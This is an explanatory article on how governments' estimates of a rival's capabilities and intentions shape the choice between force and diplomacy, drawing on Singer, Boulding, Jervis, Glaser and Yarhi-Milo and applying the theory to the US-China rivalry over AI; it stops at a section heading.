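# How governments' perceptions of rivals' AI capabilities shape military and political responses

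## What is a perceived threat, and what can a government do about it?

In international relations, a perceived threat is the danger that a government believes it faces from another state. The belief can guide policy even when it is wrong. A government that overestimates a rival may arm against a danger that does not exist, and one that underestimates a rival may act too late. Scholars developed most of the theory by studying the two world wars and the Cold War, when the capabilities in question were fleets, armies and missiles. Governments now also assess their rivals' artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly in the rivalry between the United States and China, though they have much less that they can count. As with earlier capabilities, the question is whether a government's perception of its rival determines its choice between force and talks.

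### Capability times intent

The American political scientist J. David Singer put the idea of threat into one line in 1958:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability here means the harm a rival could do, and intent means how much it wants to do it. Intelligence agencies already thought in these terms (the Central Intelligence Agency titled a November 1950 estimate *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*), but Singer's version was the one that lasted. Helen Greenhough encountered it as received wisdom while working as a defence analyst. In *The origin of threat assessment*, she traces it back to his article and reports that people in defence still use it.

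Because perceived threat is estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, it falls to zero if either estimate does. France's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but they hardly worry Washington because it sees little hostile intent. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability, and proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping instead of dismantling them or converting them to other uses. Greenhough observes that the Cold War ended through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell and its hostility went with it. She puts the resulting threat at zero, which slightly overstates the change, since Russia kept the warheads and hostile intent can return.

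The figures below compare a strong rival that seems mild with a weak one that seems hostile. They only show how the formula works, because no one can measure intent on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rival | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat | Threat if capability rose to 1 | Threat if intent rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and mild | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
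| Weak and hostile | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both threats come to 0.08 today. If the strong rival turned fully hostile, the threat would grow tenfold, but more arming could add almost nothing because that rival already has most of the capability it could have. The threat it poses therefore depends almost entirely on its intentions. The threat from the weak rival would grow fivefold if it reached full strength but only two and a half times if it turned fully hostile, so a government facing it has most reason to watch that rival's capabilities.

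Errors in the two estimates also multiply, so two moderate overestimates can more than double the perceived threat. If a government overestimates both a rival's strength and its hostility by 50%, the threat it perceives is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the true one.

The formula gives the size of a threat but has no term for the kind of response. A government that perceives a threat of 0.08 could respond with a new bomber programme, a summit meeting or a trade embargo. The decision to use force seems to involve judgements that Singer left out. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) argued that a country is especially likely to strike when it believes all three of the following: that it could win a war now, that it has little chance of a good diplomatic settlement, and that its military position will get worse. These beliefs are logically independent, but Jervis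 suspected that they are linked in leaders' minds, because someone who despairs of both diplomacy and the long run has a motive to exaggerate the chance of a quick victory, the only way out left.

### The kinds of response

A military response means arming, deploying forces, sabotage or attack, or threatening any of these. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two examples of the argument for arming. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, called on the United States to invest more in AI, and in 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, warned about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". A cyberattack on the data centre where a rival trains its AI models would be a more violent military response.

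A political response consists of talks, agreements, reassurance, information exchange or voluntary restraint. For example, two governments might set up a hotline to warn each other of AI accidents, or promise each other to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Economic coercion, which covers export controls, blacklists and sanctions, needs its own category. An export control, such as the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, targets the capability term in Singer's formula without violence. But it is not conciliatory, and the target country may well take it as evidence of hostile intent. If such measures were classed as military responses, almost every commercial dispute would look like a step toward war. Classing them as political responses would be worse, because trying to cripple a rival's industry would then count as conciliatory.

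Governments often combine the categories. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy blockaded the island while President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exchanged letters. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes how Khrushchev, as he signalled that he would withdraw his missiles, also told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could not launch a successful attack on the United States, so that Kennedy would see no reason to strike first. He was trying to lower American estimates of both Soviet capability and hostile intent. When a government combines responses, it is usually useful to observe which category the mixture shifts toward as the government's beliefs change.

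### Images

The estimates in the formula come mostly from a picture that the government already holds. The economist Kenneth Boulding (1959), in *National Images and International Systems*, called this picture an image. He started from a mathematical model by Lewis Richardson, in which the rate at which one nation's hostility toward another changes depends on how hostile the other is, so the two starting levels determine the whole course of the quarrel. Boulding argued that a nation has no access to the other's actual hostility and reacts to its image of that hostility, so the image belongs in the equation.

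For Boulding, an image is built up from past messages, but it has a structure, and it grows and resists change according to its own rules. When events disappoint people who hold a false image, they may revise it. Boulding only presumed that the image would tend to move closer to the truth over time if the revisions went in the right direction, and in the meantime the government acts on the image it has.

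He also warned that a nation does not hold a single image. A few powerful people decide on war and treaties, and a large public lives with the results. Leaders can shape the public's images through schools and propaganda, but they lose power if their own images stray too far from the public's. He thought that leaders in long-established nations mostly share a picture that they, like everyone else, learned as children. An intelligence report about a rival's new technology therefore reaches people who already have a view of that rival.

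Boulding used "image" broadly, to include a nation's picture of itself. Here it means a government's settled picture of what another state wants, how strong it is and how it behaves. *Images in International Relations*, which sets out an experimental test of the idea, starts from four ideal types of image: enemy, ally, colony and degenerate (a state in decay). It derives them from how a person judges the other state's relative power and culture, and whether it offers a threat or an opportunity. Because perceived strength is part of the image, it is easy to mistake a reaction to a rival's strength for a reaction to its supposed character.

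### The security dilemma, and intentions that change

Two governments can see each other as threats even if neither wants to attack anyone. Jervis's 1978 article is the standard account of the reason, which is called the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. The British objected when Germany built a powerful fleet. Jervis thought they were right to see that fleet as a weapon against Britain, but that they overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies had already been to the Royal Navy.

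The security dilemma is worse when leaders do not know they are in one. A government that is sure everyone can see its peaceful purposes will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its weapons. Jervis's example is the 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning an attack, and suggested that any country that complained should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet protest would confirm Soviet guilt. Scholars who think wars typically grow out of such misreadings hold the spiral model, while those who trace war to aggressors who expect no resistance hold the deterrence model. Awareness of the dilemma can also mislead leaders. In the 1930s the British, partly because of their beliefs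 about the origins of the First World War, were ready to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and they treated an aggressor as though he were merely insecure.

Even a government that reads its rival's intentions correctly knows only what the rival intends now. Leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, and Jervis lists new leaders, shifting values and new opportunities among the things that can make a contented state discontented. A perfect inspector could report on today's weapons but not on the aims of a future government. In the table above, this matters most for the strong and mild rival. Its intent of 0.1 might last a generation or end with the next change of leader, but its capability of 0.8 would remain. Fear of such a change is the main argument for a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger before it poses an immediate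 danger.

How long a government can safely wait depends on its position. Jervis notes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because, as an island power, it had time to stop an aggressor once the aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it interfered in other states' affairs early and often, which Britain thought unnecessary.

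### What a government sees in a rival's AI

A rival's AI capability is itself hard to pin down. CNAS points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. It has uses across most industries, and its military effects may come through the economy. CNAS gives the industrial revolution as the precedent. Europe, China and India had roughly equal levels of industrialisation per head in 1790. By 1900 Europe accounted for 62 percent of the world's manufacturing output and China for 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A government with this history in mind may feel threatened by a rival's AI long before the rival uses it in battle.

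In practice the government can look in three places:

- Frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Outsiders can test the ones that a rival's companies release.
- Computing power: the specialised chips, and the data centres and electricity to run them, that developers need for training new models and for using them at scale.
- Military use, for example in drones, intelligence analysis or cyber operations, much of which armed forces keep secret.

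A country can be strong in one of the three and weak in another. It might have excellent models but too few chips to use them widely, or plenty of chips but an army that has barely begun to use AI. Distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, makes a country's capabilities even harder to judge. A company that distils another country's model may score close to the leader on tests without being able to produce the next advance alone, and a foreign government that relies on those scores will overrate it.

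Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Some people expect the first country to build AGI to gain such an advantage. Others doubt it, but the belief is enough to create a perceived threat. Such an advantage would put every rival in Austria's position, because no rival could do anything if the leader's intentions later changed for the worse. Rivals would therefore have to respond before the leader gained the advantage, rather than wait to see how it behaved.

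Believing in an AI arms race can do harm even if the belief is exaggerated. In 2021, CNAS judged that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. It also warned that governments that think they are in one may skimp on testing to field systems before their rivals, and that an unsafe system could then cause unintended escalation. The 2021 judgment about the pace of competition is dated, but the danger CNAS described arises whenever two governments each believe the other is hurrying.

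### Putting the question to a test

Britain and France responded differently to Germany between the world wars, and Jervis gives two reasons. First, they had different images of Germany. The British thought that conciliation could win it over to the existing order, while the French saw a standing menace, kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Second, in the years just after the First World War, France was willing to give up more of other things for the sake of security. Two governments could therefore hold the same image of a rival and still choose different policies, because one would give up more for security than the other.

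Jervis pointed out in 1988 that a leader may begin with no clear perception of a rival and develop one that fits the actions already taken. In the archives, such a leader looks exactly like one whose perception came first. Public statements don't help either, since leaders say things about rivals that they merely want others to believe.

A fair test therefore has to hold the rival's strength constant and change only the government's image of it, meaning what kind of state the government takes it to be, before the government chooses a response. If governments arm against an enemy but negotiate with an equally strong friend, images matter in the way Boulding supposed. If they respond the same way to both, the response depends on strength or on something else, such as geography or how much they value safety.

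## Does a government's view of its rival's intentions decide between force and diplomacy?

In theory, the choice between force and diplomacy depends almost entirely on how a government sees its rival's intentions. The two standard accounts of how rivalries end in war recommend opposite policies, and which one to follow depends mainly on what the rival wants. In experiments, people also chose harsher policies toward a state they saw as an enemy, although the participants were not government leaders. The main exception is a rival whose strength is frightening regardless of its intentions, and a government that expects AI to be decisive may see its rival that way.

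### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Robert Jervis set out the spiral model and the deterrence model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Both explain war as the result of a state wrongly predicting how another will react. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, breaks them into steps.

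In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival instead becomes frightened or angry, so it widens its aims or grows more willing to fight for them. The government concludes that its first punishment was too mild and imposes another, which hardens the rival further. Two states with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, and the model's remedy is conciliation.

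In the deterrence model, the government begins with a concession that it expects to satisfy the rival. But the rival thinks its threats produced the concession and that more threats will produce more, so it raises its demands. When the government changes course and threatens to fight, the rival does not believe it, pushes too far and triggers a war. This sequence requires the government to misjudge the effect of its concession and the rival to later misjudge the government's resolve. The model's remedy is to stand firm from the start.

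Threatening a frightened state makes it more frightened, and making concessions to an aggressor leads it to ask for more. The choice between threats and concessions matters little when both would work or both would fail. But when only one would work, a government cannot play safe by picking whichever policy sounds more prudent.

American policy toward Korea in 1950 failed first to deter an attack and then to reassure China. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, treats Dean Acheson's speech that year, which left South Korea outside America's defensive perimeter, as a failure to deter a coming attack. That autumn, as American troops moved toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, Jervis recounts, American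 leaders still believed it had had no reason for alarm, so they could explain its attack only as unremitting hostility to the United States.

Jervis thinks supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about what particular states want. Cold War hawks and doves could agree that threats provoke frightened states and that concessions encourage aggressors, and still disagree about policy because they judged Moscow's intentions differently. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a government's view of its rival to decide its response.

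Intentions are not quite the whole of it, though. The course handout adds several conditions:

- Some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors. They take firmness as an unprovoked attack, so appeasing them may be safer.
- A concession to a demand that the rival itself considers illegitimate suggests a wider weakness than a concession to a fair one.
- Strong states are more dangerous to appease than weak ones, because they are more likely to believe that their threats did the work.
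- Some concessions add to the rival's power to take more. Territory with factories on it is an obvious case, and advanced AI chips could be another.

The last two conditions concern strength, so capability enters the choice even in a theory about intentions.

It is also hard to tell from events which model fits. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly hostile moves through the 1930s, ending with the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis argues that this apparent spiral mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China and the United States would rather fight than allow it. Historians have had the same argument about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that neither Britain nor France wanted that war and that their countermoves magnified a trivial quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey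 replied that mastery of North America was at stake from the beginning, and that the early moves were small only because each side expected an easy victory.

Some spirals involve no misperception. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera calls a spiral a tragedy when a state enters a security dilemma knowingly because it sees no other way to be safe. He calls it a blunder when a state wrongly expects others to give in to threats, or fails to see what interests it is injuring. A more accurate image of the rival could prevent blunders but not tragedies, because both governments in a tragic spiral already see each other accurately.

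### Greedy states and frightened states

Jervis's models describe a frightened state that wants only security and an aggressor that has nothing to fear. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, pointed out that fear and ambition can occur together. He calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. A state that is not greedy may still start a war if it thinks it must do so to survive, so even a contented rival may need deterring. Combining the two traits gives four kinds of rival:

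| | Feels secure | Feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Little danger of conflict | Spiral model: reassurance works, threats backfire |
| **Greedy** | Deterrence model: threats work, concessions backfire | Neither model: needs both deterrence and reassurance |

Glaser thought the insecure greedy state was the most important type that the earlier models had missed. Threats are necessary to restrain its ambitions, but they also make it more afraid, which makes war more likely. Insecure states are less willing to compromise, use more confrontational tactics in crises, and have more reason to attack before their position gets worse.

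The deterrence model avoids this problem by assumption. Glaser lists five of its assumptions: the adversary is highly expansionist, the two sides share few interests, the adversary understands that the defender is not greedy, the adversary sees concessions as weakness, and backing down on one issue damages credibility on others. The third assumption is the doubtful one in most real rivalries. If the adversary thinks the defender may attack it, the defender's threats will frighten it as well as restrain it.

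Glaser's distinction also changes what historians have to prove. Critics often argue that the spiral model is refuted by evidence that Germany wanted expansion before 1914 and deliberately provoked the war. Glaser replies that they must also show that insecurity was not the reason Germany wanted to expand.

A government facing an insecure and greedy rival would do best with forces that can stop an attack but are of little use for starting one. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy, adopted without any agreement, has most of the features of a cooperative policy. Some military responses can therefore reassure a rival. A government that hardens its power grid against AI-assisted hacking makes itself safer without making its rival's grid more vulnerable. Developing AI tools to break into the rival's grid is also a military response, but it would threaten the rival.

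These categories are also matters of degree, since a state may be slightly or extremely greedy. A government can only estimate where its rival falls, and it has to act on that estimate.

### How much suspicion is enough?

A simple decision rule, with invented losses, illustrates the choice. Let p be the probability the government assigns to the rival being an aggressor. If the government arms against a peaceful rival, it suffers a loss S, which includes the wasted money and the hostility it has provoked. If it conciliates an aggressor, it suffers a loss A. Arming against an aggressor or conciliating a peaceful rival brings no loss.

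The expected cost of arming is (1 − p) × S, because the mistake happens only if the rival is peaceful. The expected cost of conciliating is p × A. Arming is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × S < p × A, which rearranges to p > S / (S + A)

With S = 2 and A = 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2, so the government should arm if it thinks there is more than one chance in five that the rival is an aggressor. Suppose the rival is building an AI system that the government expects to be decisive. Conciliating an aggressor would then be a catastrophe, so A might be 98. The threshold falls to 2/100, or 0.02, and the government should arm if it thinks there is more than one chance in fifty.

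A lower threshold makes the government's view of its rival matter less to its choice. If a change in the rival's leadership raised a government's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.5, the government would switch from conciliation to arming under the first set of costs. Under the second set, it would already be arming, and it would continue even if the new leaders were reassuring, unless it became almost certain that they were peaceful.

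Jervis quotes Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, as saying that Americans in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up their arms, because if the Russians turned out not to be aggressive the only loss would be money. This argument fits the rule with S set close to zero, where almost any doubt justifies arming. The spiral model implies a larger S. Schaub's example of what S can include is Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev meant to deter an American attempt at regime change that he believed was imminent, but he brought on the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

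The threshold rises again if arming can itself start a war. Suppose arming against a peaceful rival carries a 20 percent chance of a war that would cause a loss of 100. The expected loss from war is 20, so S rises from 2 to 22. If arming against an aggressor carries the same risk, the government loses an expected 20 in that case too, and arming saves it only 78 of the 98 it would have lost.

| Situation | Cost of arming against a peaceful rival | Saved by arming against an aggressor | Arm if p is above |
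|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weapon | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| AI believed to be decisive | 2 | 98 | 0.02 |
| Decisive AI, and arming may start a war with a peaceful rival | 22 | 98 | 0.18 |
| Decisive AI, and arming may start a war with either kind of rival | 22 | 78 | 0.22 |

A modest risk of war therefore fully offsets the effect of making the rival's AI decisive. Two governments that see a rival the same way could reach opposite conclusions if one thinks sabotage or a military build-up would stay under control and the other does not.

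Real governments can also hedge. Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the government is wrong about its rival. That means combining firmness with reassurance, though he admits that neither politicians nor academics have fully worked out how. Suppose such a policy brings a loss of 1 whichever kind of rival the government faces. With the ordinary weapon, hedging is then better than both arming and conciliating when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. With decisive AI, that range widens to between about 0.01 and 0.5, so slight suspicion would no longer be a reason to arm.

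The best choice then depends on how well the hedge performs against an aggressor. If the hedge leads to a loss of 20 against an aggressor and still 1 otherwise, it is the best choice only when the probability that the rival is an aggressor is between about 0.013 and 0.048. People who agree about a rival's intentions can still disagree about whether to hold talks, because they disagree about whether an agreement would hold if the rival turned out to be an aggressor.

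Jervis judges that states are more likely to overestimate each other's hostility than to underestimate it, for two reasons. First, threatening acts, such as crises and new weapons, are dramatic, while cooperative ones can pass almost unnoticed. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West. Second, leaders find hostile motives in gestures that a neutral observer would call partly cooperative. Jervis thinks John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, did this with Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s.

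The other source of error is leaders' confidence that everyone can see their peaceful purposes, as Acheson showed over NATO. Leaders with this confidence rarely study how their own conduct looks from abroad. Jervis's 1982 article *Deterrence and Perception* gives the example of Theodore Roosevelt, who exaggerated a quarrel with Japan in 1907 and 1908 so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. The British instead concluded that Washington needed a warning.

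The value of p also changes after the government acts. If it arms and the rival arms in response, that response looks like evidence of aggression, and p goes up. With a threshold of 0.02, a government could start arming on very weak evidence, and the rival's response could soon look like much stronger evidence.

### What the experiments found

To test whether views of a rival's intentions decide between force and diplomacy, researchers have changed people's image of another state and then asked them how to respond to it. Most of these studies used imaginary conflicts or real rivals from before the current competition in AI.

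*Images in International Relations*, the 1997 study by Richard Herrmann, James Voss, Tonya Schooler and Joseph Ciarrochi, tested whether people's beliefs about another state's motives, strength and way of making decisions fit together into a single image, such as that of an enemy. For three of the four types of image tested, they did, even among people with little experience of analysing foreign affairs. When the researchers considered people's feelings about the state together with their beliefs, the enemy image also predicted the policy people chose. The evidence for a link between image and policy is therefore best for the image that matters most in a rivalry. It also suggests that a government's response may depend partly on dislike as well as on its estimate of the danger.

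Schafer (1997), in *Images and policy preferences*, came closer to testing Boulding's idea. He put subjects into a simulated international conflict and primed them to think of the opponent as historically hostile or friendly, and as culturally similar or different. They then chose policies on a scale from cooperation to conflict, and those primed with a hostile history chose more conflictual ones. Cultural difference made subjects dislike the opponent in every condition, but it made their policies harsher only when the relationship was already hostile. If the same holds between governments, the difference between the American and Chinese political systems would matter less by itself than by aggravating an existing rivalry.

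Another simulation from the same year suggests that a better image of a rival does not necessarily lead to a better policy. In *Cooperation in an objective conflict of interest?* (1997), contact between the opposing groups improved their images of each other but had no effect on the policies preferred by individuals or by the groups that made the decisions. The result may differ from Schafer's because these subjects had a real conflict of interest, as the title indicates, and liking the other side did not remove it.

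Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, used a real adversary, Iran. In October and November 2018, they asked 1,000 Americans recruited through the polling company YouGov whether the United States should cooperate with Iran to defeat the terrorist group ISIS in Syria. All subjects read that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA thought this necessary, and that a fictional Senator Ramsey, who had once opposed working with Iran, had changed his mind. For half the subjects, his earlier opposition had been blunt but in plain language. For the other half, he had called Iran's rulers an apocalyptic cult and compared an agreement with them to one with the devil. Ghosn and Bayram also varied whether he was a Republican or a Democrat.

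On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), average support for cooperation was 2.85 when a Republican Ramsey had avoided the insults and 2.45 when he had used them. The estimated chance that a subject would strongly support cooperation fell from 20 percent to 9 percent, and the chance of strong opposition rose from 7 percent to 16 percent. The same insults lowered support less when Ramsey was a Democrat. Iran's military strength and the military case for working with it were the same in every version of the story, so the drop came from the way Ramsey had described the country.

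But the effect is a shift of 0.4 on a scale that spans three points, and 64 percent of all subjects still supported cooperation. Ghosn and Bayram acknowledge that Americans already saw Iran as an enemy, so their wording could only bring an existing image to mind. They also asked about joining forces against a third party, which is easier to win support for than reassuring the adversary itself.

An older experiment they describe bears more directly on arms negotiations. Researchers showed Americans a disarmament plan and attributed it either to President Reagan or to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. People were more likely to endorse the plan, and to think it good for the United States, when they believed it was Reagan's. An offer to limit AI could lose support in the same way if a rival government proposes it first.

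### Evidence on AI weapons

Experiments on AI itself have mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed them, as she recalls in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firm this opposition was by giving some people a reason the weapons might be needed, such as that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

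In Horowitz's study, support for autonomous weapons rose when they seemed more necessary. Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he left out a scenario in which they were worse than other weapons because he already knew that people opposed them and wanted to see what might change their minds. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but when given no added reason to support the weapons, respondents answered much as people did in Carpenter's survey.

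Horowitz said in a talk that people's moral qualms about autonomous weapons go away once adversaries are already developing and deploying them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. His remark gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If he is right, a belief about the rival's capability was enough to change people's minds, whatever they thought the rival intended to do with it.

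*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a more recent and far larger survey, conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, ranging from decision support without lethal force to weapons that kill with no human involved. These fully autonomous weapons had the least support in every country.

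The belief that AI in general is beneficial was the best predictor of support for military AI, followed by a hawkish attitude to the use of force. Views of particular rivals mattered in some places. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity and support it despite the risks.

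This was a survey in which the researchers did not tell anyone that a rival's AI was strong or weak, so the results cannot show that a change in the rival's AI would change anyone's policy. Europeans who distrust Russia may also differ from other Europeans in many ways, including how close they live to the Russian border.

### From experimental subjects to governments

People who answer surveys have little information and nothing at stake. Ghosn and Bayram expect enemy images to have a stronger hold on the public than on leaders, who see classified evidence and can weigh their options better. But expertise doesn't guarantee flexibility. They cite the first President Bush, who resisted changing his beliefs about Gorbachev until the Berlin Wall fell. A government's leaders and its intelligence agencies may also look at different signs of a rival's intentions.

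The public's image of a rival constrains even leaders who do not share it. Ghosn and Bayram argue that politicians who vilify a rival limit their own options, because voters remember the vilification when the politicians later want a deal. If so, years of harsh speeches about another country's AI companies would make talks with that country harder, though not impossible. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed a missile treaty with it.

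In the experiments, the image of the rival comes before the policy choice because the experimenter supplies it. History leaves that order open, and in a government the policy may come first. Politicians use enemy images to win support for military spending they already want. Jervis adds that people exaggerate the value of a goal to justify the effort they have put into it, so a government that has spent heavily on a rivalry has a motive to keep believing in it. The experiments cannot show whether the image or the policy came first in any particular government.

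Power and geography may also account for both a government's view of its rival and its choice between force and diplomacy. Schafer varied the history and culture of the opponent, and Ghosn and Bayram varied a senator's words about Iran. Neither study varied the rival's strength, so neither shows whether a large enough difference in strength would outweigh the effect of the image. Jervis's judgment of Britain before the First World War suggests that it can. He thinks a different British image of Germany might have led to a policy that satisfied the Germans. But he also says Britain could not safely have let Germany win another war in Europe, whatever Germany's goals were.

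So far the decision rule has assigned no cost to conciliating a peaceful rival. For Britain that cost, C, would have been high, because a peaceful Germany that dominated the continent could have turned hostile later. If C is greater than S, arming has the lower expected cost at every value of p, even if the government is certain that its rival is peaceful today. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage may see its rival's programme in the same way. A better view of the rival's intentions would then not persuade it to hold back, though the danger that arming would lead to war still might.

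## How do leaders and intelligence agencies judge what a rival intends?

Leaders and intelligence agencies usually judge a rival's intentions from different evidence. Leaders rely on what they already believe and their impressions of the people they meet, while agencies rely on the weapons they know how to count. Leaders and agencies in the same government can therefore judge the same rival differently. AI weakens both kinds of evidence, because outsiders cannot count models as they count missiles, and private companies do most AI development. American officials judging China have instead looked at the ties between Chinese firms and the state, which are better evidence of what the state could do than of what it wants.

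### Weapons, actions and impressions

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares three explanations of how observers decide whether a rival is expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo. An opportunistic state, in her terms, would like more power but does not pursue it when the sacrifices look large.

According to the capabilities thesis, leaders and intelligence agencies look at the rival's military strength and whether it is growing. Arms are expensive, so a build-up suggests hostile aims and a cut is reassuring. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at actions other than arming that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one, or joining an institution that limits what the state can do. They would ignore promises, which a hostile state can make as easily as a peaceful one. If the rival signs an arms treaty, observers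 should change their minds at the signing under the behaviour thesis, but only once the weapons are gone under the capabilities thesis.

Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, the selective attention thesis, accounts for the judgments of leaders and agencies separately. Leaders notice evidence that fits their existing view of the rival and their theories of how states behave. Riots in the rival's capital will alarm a leader who thinks governments start wars to distract their citizens, but a colleague without that theory will ignore the riots. Leaders also give extra weight to vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side, even though a hostile rival can easily act friendly.

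Intelligence agencies put most of their effort into tracking armed forces, which sit in known garrisons and have to exercise from time to time. Governments also ask them to estimate a rival's intentions. No reliable method exists for this, so in this account agencies infer intentions from weapons out of habit and expertise, whether or not weapons are good evidence.

Yarhi-Milo tested the three explanations on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and on American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. Selective attention fitted all three cases best. The behaviour thesis explained some of the leaders' judgments, and the capabilities thesis mainly explained the agencies' judgments.

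### Reagan and his intelligence agencies

The clearest split between the White House and the intelligence agencies came in Reagan's second term, when both observed the same Soviet actions between 1985 and 1988. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles in 1987, announced a withdrawal from Afghanistan in February 1988, and later that year proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Meanwhile, the American defence establishment believed that Soviet military power was still growing.

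Reagan still regarded the Soviet Union as expansionist in 1986. He began to reconsider during 1987, and by the Moscow summit of May 1988 he was saying that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the domestic reforms as reasons, as the behaviour thesis predicts. But Reagan also cited his four meetings with Gorbachev, whom he came to call a friend. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and he was impressed when some of them received exit permits, though granting these required little sacrifice from Moscow.

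The agencies concluded from the same record that Gorbachev wanted a tactical pause in the rivalry so that the West would spend less on arms while the Soviet economy recovered, and that his long-term goals had not changed. They judged that the missile treaty left the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war intact. They did not revise their estimate of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had revised theirs. Even five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they warned in a national estimate that an unprovoked attack on Western Europe was possible.

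If an agency infers intent from capability, overestimating a rival's strength also leads it to overestimate the rival's hostility, and the two errors multiply in Singer's formula. American agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and military spending in the 1980s, and Yarhi-Milo thinks this contributed to their overestimate of Soviet hostility. The agencies also reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future weapons and then using those estimates to infer intentions.

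Leaders disagreed with each other too. The secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, never accepted that Gorbachev's actions showed a change of aims. Yarhi-Milo counts this against theories in which people learn rationally from costly signals, but Weinberger may have been rational. He may have believed that a clever aggressor would do everything Gorbachev did. To use invented numbers, an official might put the chance that a rival is expansionist at 0.8. If he thinks an expansionist state would leave Afghanistan with probability 0.1 and a peaceful state with probability 0.5, the withdrawal should lower his estimate to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If he thinks both are equally likely to leave, his estimate should stay at 0.8.

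Reagan began negotiating with the Soviet Union while he still saw it as expansionist, which suggests that a leader's image of a rival does not always decide policy. He first met Gorbachev in 1985, and the two governments agreed the missile treaty in 1987, before the events that finally changed his mind about Soviet intentions. The negotiations also helped to change his view.

### The same pattern under Carter and Chamberlain

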